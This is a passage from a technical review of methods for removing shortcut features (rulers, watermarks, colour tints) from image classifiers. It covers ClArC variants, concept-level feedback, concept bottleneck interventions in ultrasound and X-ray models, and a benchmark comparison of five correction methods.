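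The correction depends on the accuracy of **v**. Suppose the first unit in a layer responds to rulers, the second responds to ragged borders, and the malignancy score is their sum. A melanoma without a ruler has activations (0, 5), so its score is 5. For simplicity, let **v**ᵀ**z** be zero.

| Direction removed | New activations | New score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the ruler alone | (0, 5) | 5 |
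| (0.8, 0.6), ruler mixed with border | (−2.4, 3.2) | 0.8 |

The second direction could result if the images with rulers also tended to show ragged borders. Removing that direction takes away most of the evidence for a melanoma photographed without a ruler. P-ClArC also changes the activations for every class, although a feature that is a shortcut for one class may be necessary for recognizing another.

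A later variant, right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), trains the network further instead of adding a layer. It adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = classification error + λ(∇f(**a**) · **v**)²

The dot product is the sensitivity that TCAV uses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developers can also apply the penalty only to selected classes. Two approaches from earlier in the audit are related to these. Chormai's team subtracted the relevance of a whole subspace from the output, and Pal's team reduced a classifier's sensitivity to selected latent dimensions.

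### Feedback on concepts instead of pixels

A network can learn from an expert's feedback about which features are irrelevant. Experts commonly give this feedback by marking the parts of an image that the network should or should not use, but this works poorly when the shortcut and the real feature occupy the same pixels. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) introduced the CLEVR-Hans dataset to study this problem.

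The images show computer-generated scenes with simple objects. In the smaller version of the dataset, the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training images. The second class contains a small metal cube and a small sphere, and the sphere is always metal in the training images. The third class has no shortcut. In the test images, the large cube's colour and the small sphere's material vary.

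An ordinary convolutional network scored 99.6% on validation images that had the same shortcuts as the training data, but 70.3% on the test images. The team then trained it to produce heatmaps that highlighted the relevant objects. Test accuracy rose only to 70.8%, since a heatmap that highlights the large cube doesn't show whether the network uses its shape or its colour.

Their alternative splits the task between two networks. The first turns the image into a table that lists each object's position, shape, size, material and colour, and the second predicts the class from the table. Integrated gradients then assigns relevance to the table's entries, so an explanation can show that the second network used the colour grey. Feedback also refers to these entries, and a loss term penalises explanations that disagree with it.

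| Model | Test accuracy, 3 classes | Test accuracy, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network, feedback on heatmaps | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Object table | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Object table, feedback on concepts | 91.3% | 95.0% |

Feedback on heatmaps helped in the larger version of the dataset, though less than the object table alone. In the last row, the simulated user supplied the correct rule for every class. Nobody could write such a complete rule for melanoma, so these figures show what is possible with nearly perfect feedback.

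A more realistic test used the single rule "never use grey". On the three-class data, accuracy for the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The average for the other two classes must therefore have fallen from about 96% to about 83%, although grey is not part of any class's real rule. This may be because the network relied more on other shortcuts, such as the metal sphere, when it could no longer use grey. Results varied considerably between runs, so the size of this drop is uncertain, but the drop shows why a correction needs to be tested on every class.

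The method also needs a first network that can recognise the relevant concepts. Stammer and colleagues trained theirs on labelled scenes from the dataset that CLEVR-Hans is based on.

### Changing concepts in ultrasound and X-ray models

Medical models rarely come with such a table of concepts, but developers can add one. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) learned a linear map from the features of existing image encoders to those of BioMedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text. They used the mapped features to predict a list of concepts, and a final linear layer predicted the diagnosis from the concepts alone, a design called a concept bottleneck model. The list had 34 concepts for ovarian ultrasound scans, such as solid components and fluid in the abdomen, and 10 for chest X-rays.

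When the model misclassifies an image, an algorithm looks for a small set of concepts that would correct the prediction:

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly the score for the correct class responds to each of them.
2. Set the top concept to 0 and then to 1, and check whether either value gives the correct answer.
3. If neither does, try every combination of 0 and 1 for the top two concepts, then the top three, up to a fixed limit.

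An expert can then judge whether the concepts that change the prediction are medically relevant. The team also retrained the final layer on the changed concept lists, paired with the correct diagnoses. The table shows the accuracies.

| Test data | Baseline | Concept model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, same source | 89.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Ultrasound, different source | 73.0% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
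| Chest X-rays | 53.7% | 57.0% | 59.0% |

On the 164 ultrasound scans from the same source, the concept model was 4 percentage points less accurate than the baseline, a difference of only six or seven images. Retraining did not recover the loss, and it brought only small gains on the other two datasets. For one finding, fluid in the lungs, retraining lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.80.

These results don't measure whether retraining removed a shortcut. Thapa and colleagues illustrate such removal only with individual cases. Domain experts reviewed predictions and interventions for the ultrasound scans, but the team doesn't report how many experts took part.

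This kind of retraining also might not remove a shortcut. Suppose most malignant scans carry a text label, and the model calls a benign scan malignant because the scan has one. Setting "text label" to 0 corrects the prediction, so the new training example is "no label, benign". That example fits the shortcut, and the model already classifies it correctly. To weaken the shortcut, the model would need more examples of "label, benign".

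### Five corrections compared

Papers that introduce a correction method often test it on data with hundreds of counterexamples. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five methods under harder conditions. In all but one dataset, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the rarest combination of class and shortcut appeared in only 8 training images and 2 validation images.

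- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equally many images from each of the four groups of class and shortcut.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the whole network, giving more weight to groups with high losses.
- P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction, followed here by some further training.
- RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction.
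- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses a generative model to change each image just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the new image joins the training data with its original label.

CFKD thus produces the counterexamples needed to correct a model that relies on a shortcut. For example, if adding a ruler to a picture of a benign mole makes the classifier predict that it is malignant, the edited picture becomes a new training example labeled benign.

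The team tested all five on ResNet-18 networks. The tasks, with their shortcuts in parentheses, were to judge the brightness of a small square (background brightness), recognise smiling faces (watermark opacity), recognise blond hair (gender), detect breast-cancer metastases in tissue (the colour tint of each hospital's images) and classify the maturity of ovarian follicles (follicle size). In the "symmetric" versions, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images. In the "asymmetric" versions, half the images in one class had the shortcut feature, compared with only 2% in the other. The follicle dataset of 1,507 images kept its natural correlation between size and maturity.

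The table's first column of figures shows the average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent, before any correction. The other columns show how many percentage points each method added, calculated from the published results. In these results, the methods that need shortcut labels received correct ones.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
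| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
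| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets and was the only method that clearly helped with blond hair. But on the asymmetric tissue data it did not raise the average, and accuracy for the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not determine why, partly because a non-expert can't easily judge whether a generated tissue image is realistic.

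The comparison favours CFKD in some respects. Bender is one of CFKD's developers, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which a hospital with a shortcut problem would not have. A pathologist would have to judge the generated images instead, making 4,000 judgements for four images from each of 1,000 originals. DFR had to reuse training images, although its developers recommend separate ones. The networks had usually already learned the training images perfectly, which left DFR with little error to correct.

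### Dependence on group labels

The five methods need different amounts of labelling. Group DRO needs every training and validation image labelled for whether it contains the shortcut. DFR needs these labels for a small balanced set, and the ClArC methods need them for enough images to fit the direction. In this study, these four methods also used shortcut labels on the validation images to select the best version of the model. CFKD needs the teacher but no shortcut labels.

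Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with labels obtained through SpRAy. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they drew the group boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots of the heatmaps. For the squares, the labels were nearly perfect. In the smile task, only 20% of the non-smiling images they labelled as having an opaque watermark had one, and for blond hair they found no usable groups. An auditor who didn't already know the shortcut would probably have done worse.

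SpRAy gave usable labels for five datasets: both versions of the squares, symmetric smiling, asymmetric tissue and the follicles. The table shows the average percentage-point improvement over the uncorrected networks on these five datasets, calculated from the published results.

| Method | With correct labels | With SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Group DRO | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| P-ClArC | 13.9 | 10.7 |
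| RR-ClArC | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| CFKD | 21.3 | No labels needed |

Earlier research found that RR-ClArC usually outperforms P-ClArC. That held on eight of the nine datasets with correct labels, but on only two of the five with SpRAy labels. P-ClArC's gains were often smaller, but it improved average group accuracy in all 14 comparisons. On the squares, both methods corrected many errors in the rare groups without losing accuracy in the common groups, whereas Group DRO lost some accuracy in the common groups.

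Part of RR-ClArC's problem was choosing among the many versions of the corrected model. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor model can look perfect by chance. For smiling faces with SpRAy labels, the selected RR-ClArC version reached 57.0% on the test data, although another version would have come close to the 68.7% achieved with correct labels.

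More real counterexamples would help with both training and selection. DFR improved the follicle network by 10.2 points with 93 images per group, but it gained an average of only 3.4 points on the other eight datasets with 8 images per group. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a hospital that suspects its model relies on rulers might gain more from photographing a few dozen melanomas without rulers than from switching to a more elaborate correction method.
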